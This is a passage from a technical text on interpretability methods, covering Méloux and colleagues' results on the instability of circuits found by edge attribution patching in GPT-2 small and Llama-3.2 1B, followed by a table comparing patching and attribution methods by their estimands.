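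Méloux and colleagues computed exact edge effects for individual prompts in GPT-2 small. An edge's standard deviation across prompts was often close to half its mean effect. With EAP, the gradient approximation, it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces the uncertainty. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean.

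The circuits were less stable than one might expect from this calculation. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from each original one by sampling its prompts with replacement, then ran EAP-IG on each to find a circuit. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

| Model | Greater-Than | IOI | Subject-verb agreement |
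|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | not listed | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The average overlap was 0.56 under resampling, 0.79 when Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets of the same kind, and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. The paraphrasing average omits subject-verb agreement, but on the five combinations that both tests cover, the gap is wider, with 0.43 for resampling and 0.80 for paraphrasing. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 under resampling for calling a circuit stable. Only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement reaches it.

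Circuits can have low overlap even if the model has only one mechanism. A search keeps the edges that score above a cut-off, so a small change in scores can add or remove many edges close to it. The Jaccard index also gives a marginal edge as much weight as the most important one. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a stable core might exist inside a changing periphery. When they varied several settings at once on the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

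Their comparison of methods gives a stronger reason to doubt faithfulness as a criterion. They searched for a Greater-Than circuit in the instruction-tuned Llama in seven ways, varying the gradient method, the replacement value and how scores were combined across prompts. They measured each circuit's error as the share of prompts on which its prediction differed from the full model's. Six of the seven circuits had almost the same error, 19% or 20%. Yet two of these six, with 10 and 28 edges, shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). A researcher could not choose between them from the error alone.

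The corresponding comparison on IOI is weaker evidence. The IOI circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their disagreement with one another matters less.

Méloux and colleagues also corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings, as in causal tracing, and varied the noise strength from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the strength, and the overlap between them varied most near 0.2. We should expect some of this change even with unlimited data, because each strength defines a different baseline and therefore a different effect. A researcher can resample the prompts to check how precisely she has estimated one of these effects, but resampling doesn't help her choose which effect to estimate.

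### The methods compared

The following table takes the clean prompt as the treatment throughout. For the methods that patch, it gives the most common direction.

| Method | Starting run | Replacement | What can respond | Estimand | Interaction with the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising a component | clean | its output, with the corrupted value | everything later | total indirect effect | included |
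| Denoising a component, including causal tracing | corrupted | its output, with the clean value | everything later | pure indirect effect | excluded |
| Zero or mean ablation | clean | its output, with a fixed value m | everything later | Y(a) − Y(a, m) | depends on m |
| Path patching from head to head | clean | what one head sends to chosen receivers | MLPs on the way, and everything after the receivers | total effect along paths that reach a receiver through no other head | included |
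| Path patching of a hypothesis | clean | the input to every path outside the hypothesis | every later step on those paths | average absolute change due to those paths | included, and counted against the hypothesis |
| Edge patching | clean | what one component sends to one receiver | everything after the receiver | total effect along all paths through the edge | included |
| ACDC | clean, with rejected edges corrupted | one more edge | everything after the receiver | increase in KL divergence, given earlier rejections | depends on the order of tests |
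| EAP | clean | none; uses the gradient | everything later, to a linear approximation | approximate total effect through the edge | included, as far as the clean gradient reflects it |
| EAP-IG, input interpolation | blends of the two prompts | none; averages gradients | everything later, to a linear approximation at each blend | approximate share of the total effect | divided among the edges |
| Attribution graph | one prompt | one feature, with zero | the receiving feature only | direct effect with attention and normalisation frozen | omitted where it acts through attention or normalisation |
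| Normalised circuit faithfulness | clean | every edge outside the circuit, with corrupted values | everything the circuit's edges reach | pure effect along the circuit, divided by the total effect | excluded, except within the circuit |
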